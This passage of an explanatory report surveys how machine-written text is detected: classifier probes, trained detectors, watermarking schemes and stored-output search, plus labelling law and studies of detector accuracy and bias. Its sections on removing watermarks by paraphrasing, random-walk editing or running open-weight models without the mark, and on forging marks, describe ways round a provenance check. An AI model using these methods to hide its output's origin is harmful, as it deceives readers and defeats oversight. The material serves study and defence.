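Unlike most detectors, a chatbot can explain its verdict, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached that verdict. Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-V3 classified a GPT-3.5 text about medical malpractice as human-written, citing its detail and coherence. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classified the same passage as machine-generated, citing predictable transitions and a uniform tone. Mixtral, one of the oldest models, mentioned coherence or transitions in 83% of its explanations when it correctly flagged a machine text and in 86% when it misclassified one as human writing, so these cues can't be what decided its verdicts.

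The better models do this too. In about one in ten explanations of fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed the text was older than language models. This is a weak argument, since a model can write "2019" as easily as a person can. On machine-written prose based on a person's ideas, Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose were right 35% of the time when it used this argument, compared with 80% overall. So Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026 and asked again. At most four verdicts changed for each question, no more than when they repeated the original request. Opus 5.5 seems to have used the dates mostly to justify verdicts that rested on something else.

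GPT-6.1 Sol became more than ten percentage points better at spotting human ideas behind machine-written prose when it had to list its observations before deciding. But a teacher should judge the reliability of a verdict by the detector's measured error rates, not by how convincing its reasons sound.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model's output about a text reflects only a small part of what the model computes about it. At each layer of the network, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers, also called activations, that the model uses to predict the next token. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these activations as input and leaves the language model unchanged.

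Quaremba and colleagues, whose tests of Binoculars and RAIDAR came up earlier, ran those tests mainly to see how well linear probes would compare. Their best probe works like this:

1. Run labelled human and machine texts through Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and record the last token's hidden state at every layer. The model reads from left to right, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text.
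2. At each layer, reduce the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state to 100. The method, principal component analysis, keeps the combinations of numbers along which the texts differ most.
3. Fit a logistic regression at each layer to separate human from machine texts. Its weights, scaled to a total length of 1, form a vector v that points from the human texts towards the machine texts.
4. For a new text, measure how far its hidden state h lies along v at each of the L layers, and average the results.

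score = (1/L) × Σ hₗ · vₗ

Suppose there are two dimensions instead of 100, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A text with the state (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and one with the state (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2. The first text lies further in the machine direction.

The probe matched or beat the best of 16 other detectors in all 16 test settings, which covered different domains, languages, generators and writing tasks. In a more telling test, Quaremba and colleagues trained on one kind of text, such as Yelp reviews, and tested on another, such as scientific abstracts. The probe's AUROC was higher than the best trained competitor's every time, by 0.004 to 0.119. The paper's headline gain of 11 points (0.11) is near the top of this range, and the average gain over the 16 settings is about 0.057. The training and test texts came from the same benchmark each time, so they differed less than texts from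 two unrelated sources would.

Even so, the probe came close to its best performance with only 10 to 100 labelled texts, whereas a conventional classifier needed many more.

The likely reason is that the difference between human and machine text has a simple structure inside the model. Quaremba and colleagues found that the hidden states of machine texts vary less than those of human texts and cluster along fewer directions. Replacing the linear probe with more complex classifiers made the results worse. The directions that the probe found on different datasets were also similar, strongly within a benchmark and moderately between benchmarks. A method that fits only one direction can memorise little about the topics in its training set.

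This also shows that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't. When Yuan and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a newer and much larger relative of Llama-3-8B, to identify machine-generated text, it was right only 54% to 71% of the time. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very wide.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, used a similar method to test whether a model's activations reveal its own writing. They had four small models each summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then fed each model its own summaries and the BBC's. They averaged the activations across each summary's tokens at one layer near the middle of the model, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. Its AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for every model.

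The same study's comparison with perplexity demonstrates the capybara problem. When the model saw the original article and instructions along with the summary, perplexity alone gave an AUROC of 0.97 or more. With only the summary, it fell to between 0.32 and 0.52, no better than guessing, while detection from activations hardly got worse. The probe of Quaremba and colleagues likewise reached 0.98 on summaries, where Binoculars had done little better than guessing.

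"Self-recognition" is probably too strong a name for this. Ardoin and colleagues separated each model's summaries from human ones, but they didn't test whether the classifier could tell them from another model's summaries. The human summaries also all came from the BBC, so the classifier may partly have learned the BBC's house style. The probe in the other study used Llama's activations to detect text from GPT-4 and other models, and it did very well, which suggests that the signal is mostly common to machine text in general.

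Probes require access to a model's hidden states, so the model that reads the text must be open, though the one that wrote it need not be. A bigger uncertainty is whether a probe trained on the benchmarks, which contain text from older generators such as GPT-4, Llama and Mistral, would work on text from the 2026 models that Binoculars tends to miss.

### Training a model as a classifier

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. To build a classifier, developers replace this with a layer that gives just two scores, one for "human" and one for "machine". A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

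P(machine) = exp(machine score) / (exp(machine score) + exp(human score))

With scores of 2 for machine and −1 for human, the probability that the text is machine-generated is 0.95. The developers then train the model on labelled texts, adjusting its weights, usually all of them, so that the right label gets a higher probability. A probe, by contrast, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model already handles grammar, vocabulary and style well, so it has to learn only which differences distinguish machine text from human text.

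Training a language model to detect machine-generated text is surprisingly easy when the text is of a familiar kind. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained classifiers from DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, in about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. The classifiers separated human and machine versions of scientific abstracts almost perfectly, even when given only one sentence.

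A classifier can learn any difference between the human and machine texts it is trained on, whether or not it has to do with who wrote them. If the human examples are mostly about football and the machine examples mostly about cooking, the classifier can score perfectly by recognising the topic. Careless testing can hide this problem. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, trained a classifier on human abstracts and machine versions of them. It kept all versions of an abstract on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the classifier could have done well by recognising the research topic.

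Early trained detectors can perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In tests by Quaremba and colleagues, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.84 on scientific abstracts but 0.47 on English social media posts and 0.34 on German ones. A figure below 0.5 means the detector tended to score human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

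RADAR, a detector from 2023, was designed to withstand paraphrasing. Its developers trained it against a second model that reworded machine text to evade it, so each had to improve as the other did. This training did not prepare RADAR for other kinds of writing. Its AUROC was a nearly perfect 0.998 on news, but 0.69 on English social media and 0.33 on Russian posts.

Age is only part of the problem with these detectors. Quaremba and colleagues also trained a new RoBERTa classifier for each setting. Its performance on news was perfect when it was trained on news, but training it on other kinds of text lowered its AUROC on news to 0.78.

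### How Pangram trains its detector

Pangram, a company in Brooklyn, sells a trained classifier with which other detectors are now usually compared. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as a neural classifier that does not use perplexity. The fullest account of the method is the company's own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), which attributes the classifier's success mainly to its training data. All the error rates in the report are the company's own.

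The classifier's developers started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews. For each human text used in training, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same subject and of about the same length. For a four-star restaurant review, the prompt would ask for a four-star review of the same restaurant. For an essay, a model would first suggest a title and then write a new essay to go with it. The developers also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay". Because subject, length and format were matched, the classifier was left to learn mainly how models write.

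Adding more random pairs stopped improving accuracy at about 40,000 examples of each kind of text, and even a million examples in total didn't raise it above 98%. Emi and Spero think this is because most pairs are too easy. In this kind of training, the size of each correction depends on how far the predicted probability is from the right answer. The difference is only 0.001 when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.999, but 0.95 when it gives a probability of 0.05, so a single hard example can teach it as much as almost a thousand easy ones.

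So the developers used hard negative mining, which retrains a classifier on examples it got wrong. They ran the first version over the large pool of human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged, up to 10,000 for each kind of text. They generated a mirror for each, added both to the training set and retrained the classifier, repeating the process until it stopped improving. Without the mirrors, the classifier might have learned that, for example, any stiffly worded product review is human.

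According to the company, this cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on documents it had kept out of training. On 9,500 human-written web pages, that would mean two wrong flags instead of 218. The rate also fell sharply on emails, which the developers had deliberately left out of the training set, though the report is inconsistent about the final figure. It is zero in one table but 0.8% in a separate test on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company.

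*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of web crawls, provides some outside support for the very low rates. Pangram 4, a recent version, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the study's control period, or 0.01%. The company claims a slightly lower rate of one mistake in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026).

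### Keeping a trained detector up to date

In 2024 Emi and Spero expected Pangram to keep working as language models improved. They had tested it on seven open models that were missing from its training data, and it detected at least 99.6% of their texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But some of those models wrote much like older ones. Vicuna, for example, was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, whose writing was already well represented in Pangram's training data.

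In experiments after GPT-5.4's release, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram classified only 34% of the new model's texts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, while it remained nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's developers then retrained it, and the model card for version 3.3, published in May (Pangram, 2026), lists better detection of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 among the improvements. Pangram now reports on its *AI Detector* page that version 4 catches 99.7% of GPT-5.4's texts and the same share across 26 models. The company tests on samples it generates itself, so this figure and the earlier 34% aren't quite comparable. Still, it seems clear that a detector can miss most of a new model's texts and that retraining can fix this.

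Retraining can also introduce new errors. Pangram reported that version 3.3 produced fewer false positives overall than its predecessor, but slightly more on human-written texts translated with Google Translate.

Changes in human writing can make detectors less accurate, as new models do. Developers prefer human examples from before 2022, when they could be confident that no chatbot was involved, but these examples get more dated every year. Ren and colleagues used a simple method that estimates the share of machine text from word frequencies. After training on scientific abstracts from 2010, it estimated that language models had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero. The error came from ordinary changes in scientific English over those ten years.

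Ren and colleagues suggest updating the classifier with the unlabelled texts it has to classify. The detector needs a set of known human texts and a large batch of incoming ones. It then searches for a boundary that keeps all the known human texts on the human side while leaving as few incoming texts there as possible. Incoming human texts stay on that side because they resemble the known ones. Texts from a new language model resemble each other, so they end up together on the other side, even if the detector has never processed text from that model before.

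In experiments, the method worked almost perfectly on new models. It still needs recent writing that is certainly human, which is getting harder to find. It also needs many texts from the same source at once, so it is practical for a search engine or a large publisher but not for a teacher with one suspicious essay.

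## Watermarks and stored records of model output

The detectors described so far work from the text alone, so they depend on patterns that a model happens to produce. The company that operates the model can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that it can recognise later, or store all of the model's output and search it. Neither method requires machine text to otherwise differ from human writing, so both can keep working as models improve, but they only cover text from operators who use them.

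### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that later researchers often use as a baseline. It changes how software picks each token:

1. A hash function, which turns its input into a random-looking number, combines the preceding token with a secret key.
2. That number determines a random split of the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a share g of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
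3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities as usual.
4. It draws a token and repeats the process, with a new green list for the next position.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise about 7.4-fold. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability goes from 50% to 88%. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9%, as "Obama" might after "Barack", its probability stays at about 99.3% or higher. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices where several words would fit. A stricter version bans red tokens, which sometimes rules out the only sensible word.

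Checking a text doesn't require the language model. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the green list at each position, count the green tokens among the T tokens of the text, and compare the count with what chance would produce:

z = (green count − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

For T = 200 and g = 0.25, a writer who knows nothing about the key would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 100 green tokens has a z of about 8.2, which is practically impossible by chance. If rewriting leaves only 65 green tokens, z falls to about 2.4, which roughly one in 140 unmarked texts would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, so their detector would miss the rewritten text. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would still catch it.

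This false-positive rate is calculated, not measured on a sample of human texts, so it should hold for any human author, however predictable their style. The main exception is repetitive text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 20 times gets 20 green tokens from a single coincidence. Counting each pair of tokens only once solves this.

One test used 200-token news passages from a small open model, with half the vocabulary green. On average, about 160 tokens per passage were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of passages at the threshold of 4. It mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing text from its training data.

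### Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities

The green list makes a model use some words more often than it otherwise would, which can lower the quality of the text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, devised a scheme that avoids this while working at OpenAI in 2022. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

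r^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.7 and "large" 0.3, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The results are 0.37 for "big" and 0.70 for "large", so "large" wins although it was less likely. Over many random keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should, so any single choice looks like ordinary sampling.

The checker recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). These values average 1 per token in unmarked text. In marked text, they average 1.5 where two tokens were equally likely and 1 where only one token was possible.

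Google's watermark for its Gemini chatbot, SynthID-Text, also preserves the probabilities on average, but it picks tokens by a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024). The key and the last four tokens determine several random functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, possibly with repeats, and pairs them off. In each pair, a token with a 1 from the first function beats a token with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners compete under the second function, and the remaining two compete under the third to become the next token.

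The effect of a single round on the probabilities is easy to calculate. If M is the total probability of all tokens that got a 1, then

new P(x) = P(x) × (2 − M) for a token with a 1  
new P(x) = P(x) × (1 − M) for a token with a 0

For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and get 1, 0 and 1, then M is 0.7 and the new probabilities are 0.65, 0.09 and 0.26. With another key, the second token might get a 1, and over all keys the gains and losses cancel out. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates for each token, but software can instead apply this rule 30 times.

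The detector averages the 0s and 1s that all the functions assign to a text's tokens. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. In tests on open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme at the same text length, especially at low temperatures. It slowed one model by less than 1%. One drawback is that a model's answers to the same question become somewhat less varied.

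Before adopting the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked version and compared about 20 million responses with and without the mark. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within the range expected by chance. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure of quality, but raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no clear preference. The Gemini trial tested only quality, so it provides no evidence about how well the detector works on text that people have copied, cut or edited.

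### Searching stored output

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) examines how paraphrasing evades both watermark detection and other detectors. The researchers built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, which taught it to express the same content in other words and in a different order.

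Paraphrasing GPT-2 passages with DIPPER cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection of the green-list watermark fell from 100% to 57.2%. A milder DIPPER setting changed about a fifth of the words, and the watermark detector still caught 97.1% of the passages.

A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so Krishna and colleagues proposed searching for the meaning. The operator stores every output of its model. When someone submits a text, the system finds the most similar stored output and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. One version turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two vectors a and b by the angle between them:

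similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

An identical copy scores 1. BM25, an older search method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, worked better than the vectors. In one test, it found 95% of heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers, compared with 75% for the vectors.

When the number of stored outputs grew from 1 million to 15 million, the share of paraphrased passages that BM25 caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. Accuracy falls because a bigger collection is more likely to contain something that resembles a given human text by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter. The drop is probably larger for Wikipedia-style text because two encyclopedia articles on one subject share so many names and facts. That drop is a concern because a popular chatbot produces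 far more than 15 million answers. The method also caught fewer than a quarter of 20-word paraphrases and needed about 50 words to work well.

A match also shows only that the chatbot produced similar content, not that it was the original author. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the commas, the corrected essay goes into the database, and the student's own draft will match it.

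Storing model output is cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output would take up about 5 terabytes a month, and that a search would take about two minutes on a laptop. Privacy is a harder problem, because the operator has to keep every answer, including those that users would like deleted, and the search service can leak information. For example, someone who suspects that a colleague used a chatbot to draft a resignation letter could submit a guess at the letter and see whether it matches.

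Each company's database contains only its own models' output, so a teacher checking an essay would have to query every company. No company has a record of text from models that people run on their own computers.

### Predictable text, rewriting and forgery

Watermarking requires a choice between words, and some text allows almost no choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the examples of "The quick brown fox", which almost everyone completes the same way, and a standard programming loop. In such low-entropy text, a strong watermark would produce odd words or broken code, and a weak one would leave too little evidence to detect.

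Text from language models may become harder to watermark as the models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human preferences can reduce entropy further. Sui's comparison with professional authors is consistent with this. Lower entropy leaves less room for a watermark, though longer texts can partly compensate.

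Light editing does little damage to a watermark. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and half the vocabulary is green at each position. Someone who changes 200 tokens can create at most 400 red ones, because each token also determines the green list for the next. That leaves at least 600 green tokens and a z-score of at least 6.3. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, removing the watermark from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens, and more if the editor doesn't know the key.

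Full paraphrasing changes much more than that, but the watermark is still easier to detect in longer text. In the earlier example, rewriting left 65 green tokens out of 200, for a z of 2.4. If the text had been four times as long with the same share of green tokens, z would have been 4.9, high enough to detect the watermark even at the strict threshold.

Forgery causes the opposite error, in which a detector attributes text to a model that didn't write it. If a watermark survives light editing, someone could insert a few offensive words into a chatbot's answer and the detector would still attribute the whole text to the chatbot. People may also be able to infer from a large sample of marked text which word choices a watermark makes more likely, and imitate them. Dathathri and colleagues list such "stealing" and "spoofing" among the unsolved weaknesses of watermarks, including SynthID-Text.

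The risk of forgery is one reason for operators to keep their keys secret, even though a public detector would be more useful. Anyone with the key to a green-list watermark could add or remove the mark. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines what a safer public scheme would have to achieve. Someone who has the public key and can request any number of marked texts should be almost unable to produce another text that passes as marked, apart from permitted variations of the ones they received.

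Anyone can verify a digital signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. Changing a single character of the signed text normally invalidates the signature, so this works only for exact copies. The paper proves that a robust public watermark is possible if the operator can sign a summary of the text that stays the same under rewording, and can hide both the summary and the signature in the text. A typical signature is hundreds of bits long, which is a lot to hide in a few paragraphs.

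### Can any watermark survive a determined attacker?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. A strong one has to survive anything that an attacker with limited computing power can do without making the text much worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

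- The attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them leads to any other good answer within a practical amount of time.

Their argument depends on the attacker's goal. A cheating student needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade, not a paraphrase of the marked one. In the proof, the attacker makes one random change after another and undoes any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text no longer depends on the original, so it has no connection with the secret key. The detector then flags it only at the false-positive rate, as it would any unrelated text. That rate must be low for a watermark to be useful, so the attack nearly always succeeds.

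Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging a text is usually no harder than writing it. They concede that the second fails for prompts with only one good answer, because any small change would lower the quality. But such an answer can't carry a watermark either, because watermarking also requires many good answers to choose from. They expect attacks to get easier as models improve, partly because better models will be better judges of quality.

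The attack also lowered the average z-scores of Llama-2-7B text with three kinds of watermark. The score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. In comparisons by GPT-4, the originals rated only slightly better than the successfully attacked texts.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions in practice and found problems with each. If a long series of changes made a text independent of its starting point, nobody could tell which of two original texts it came from. In 4,555 tests, after up to 1,000 changes per text, Llama-3.1-70B identified the right original 98.8% of the time, and stronger models identified the rest. The best automatic judge of quality, a specially trained GPT-4o, had an F1 score of only 77% against human judgments. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the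 time on average, and about 10% of the time when counting only texts that people judged to be as good as the original.

These results cast doubt on how well the theorem applies to real attacks, but they don't refute it, since the theorem only describes what happens if its assumptions hold. A text can also remain traceable after its watermark is gone, because it can keep its topic and structure long after losing its excess of green words. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded even though every text remained traceable. The judges' poor performance is a stronger objection to the attack, but newer models may well be better judges. For now, the evidence suggests that a watermark can withstand casual editing and some automated attacks but is unreliable against someone with time and a good paraphraser.

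Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that anyone who has an unmarked model of similar quality doesn't need to attack the watermark, because they can generate a new text instead. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, make this easy. SynthID-Text and the other schemes above change only the step that picks tokens, so a user who controls the software can run the model without that change. Better mathematics can't fix this, so it may be the most serious limit on watermarking.

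### What the law requires for text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

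The Act leaves the method open, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, requires signatories to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens. Very short text is exempt. If the text comes in a file format that can carry metadata, signatories generally have to add digitally signed metadata as well. The code acknowledges that watermarks may be less reliable in ordinary text than in very long text. To compensate, it lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts, so an ordinary reader may have no way to check for a watermark.

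Stored records have a smaller role. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, describes logging as optional under the code. The law firm PLMJ notes that logging suits text better than images or sound but does not satisfy Article 50 on its own.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act in the EU and have to show that their own methods are adequate.

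Signing the Code of Practice is a commitment, but it doesn't prove that a company's chatbot already watermarks its text. Of these companies, only Google is well documented as using a text watermark on a large scale. Google names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among its SynthID partners in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). But SynthID also covers watermarks for images, sound and video, so a partnership doesn't show that a company marks text.

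Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires those who publish AI-generated text to disclose that it is AI-generated if its purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that this doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site therefore has to label machine-written articles that its editors haven't reviewed. Generated shopping advice may well fall outside the rule even if nobody has reviewed it.

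California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. It doesn't require text to be marked. The act was due to take effect in January 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to 2 August 2026.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text. Chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, and files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. They forbid people to remove labels maliciously, but copying the words into a new document removes the metadata, and deleting the notice takes seconds. A provider may supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep records of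 the request for at least six months.

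## How accurate detectors are on unaltered text, and whom they wrongly flag

Teachers and editors have to rely on detectors that judge the wording, because most text in circulation has no watermark they could check. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on long, unaltered documents. Others are much worse, and errors may be more common for some writers than for others.

### Commercial detectors on ordinary text

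The BFI study, cited earlier for its results on open-source detectors, mainly compares commercial ones. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models from 2025 each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and at about the same length. Jabarian and Imas then ran all the texts through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector for GPT-2.

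At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. Pangram's true error rate may not be zero, since a detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 1,992. The table gives the share of machine text that the commercial detectors missed at the same threshold.

| Generating model | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
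|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Originality.ai's poor results come mostly from the threshold of 0.5, which was much too high. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model and kind of text, so it ranked nearly all machine texts above nearly all human ones. But it gave many machine texts scores below 0.5.

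Jabarian and Imas also calculated the best threshold for each detector and kind of text, the one with the largest gap between the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts flagged. This overstates the detectors' accuracy, because it uses the test texts to set the threshold. Pangram's best thresholds were 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, values no user could have known in advance.

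Even with these thresholds, short texts were harder to classify. Pangram flagged no human-written novels or résumés, which averaged 800 to 1,000 words, but it flagged 0.5% of human-written Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of those reviews. On passages under 50 words, false-positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, and Originality.ai did not score some of the passages. Pangram missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's very short news passages, and GPTZero missed 44%. However, all the rates for such passages are multiples of one ninth, so there were probably only nine of them.

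The study's most useful idea is the "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate a user is willing to accept. The user sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on known human texts, then compares how much machine text the detectors miss. A cap of 0.5% sets the same limit on false positives for every detector, even though a score of 0.5 can mean different things on different detectors. The ranges below cover the four models that generated the machine text.

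| Cap on false positives | Pangram misses | Originality.ai misses | GPTZero misses | RoBERTa misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives and still caught nearly everything from all four models. GPTZero's detection rate collapsed under the cap because of about 14 human passages. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages evidently scored as high as machine text, and the only way to avoid flagging them was to flag nothing. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their sample of 1,992 texts is too small to test it, since a single wrong flag is already 0.05%.

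They then ran all the machine-generated texts through StealthGPT, a humanizer. Pangram missed at most 5% of the humanized texts for any model and kind of text. Originality.ai missed up to 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

The human passages came from public datasets, including Amazon and Yelp reviews, and detector companies may well have trained on some of the same texts. But the web-crawl study and the tests by Desai and colleagues described earlier also found very few false positives. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), a researcher gave Turnitin 81 essays, some human, some machine-generated and some mixed, and it flagged none of the fully human ones.

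These low rates apply to a detector's firmest verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for the "AI" labels of both GPTZero and Pangram, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts were also counted. Applicants also submit several essays, so their risk of being wrongly flagged is higher than the rate per essay. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and its errors are independent, someone who submits six has about a 3% chance of at least one false flag.

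### Readers who recognise machine text

Some people are about as good at identifying machine-generated text as the best detectors. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with machine-generated articles with the same titles. The readers had to explain every verdict.

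Four of the nine people rarely used language models or never used them for writing. They caught 57% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used models for writing or editing. Without any training or feedback, they caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

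These five then read 300 articles, half of them written by humans. The other half came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Some of these were paraphrased, and o1-pro wrote others with instructions to avoid known signs of AI. The five readers' majority vote was wrong only once, on an article by o1-pro. Pangram caught 98% or 99% of the machine articles, depending on its settings, and wrongly flagged three or four of the 150 human ones. Binoculars caught 67% of the machine articles at the looser of its two thresholds.

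The five readers cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They cited sentence structure in 36%, for example "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three items, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. Quotations came up in 22%, often because everyone in the article spoke the same way. One reader noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

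The inexperienced readers often looked at the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words models overuse. They also expected models to make more grammatical mistakes than people, but models make fewer. Vocabulary could mislead even experienced readers, typically when a human journalist had written "delve" or "crucial".

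The five readers were much less reliable individually than when they voted. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and so caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in the batch that included Claude's. Voting helped because the readers paid attention to different things and so made different mistakes.

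The vote's actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%, because the study used only five experienced readers and 150 human articles. The articles were professionally edited journalism, and the models date from 2024. The reader who did worst on Claude's articles relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, so readers probably have to keep up with new models, as trained detectors do. At the study's rates, five readers cost about $14 per article, which is affordable before a serious accusation but not for moderating a forum.

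### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

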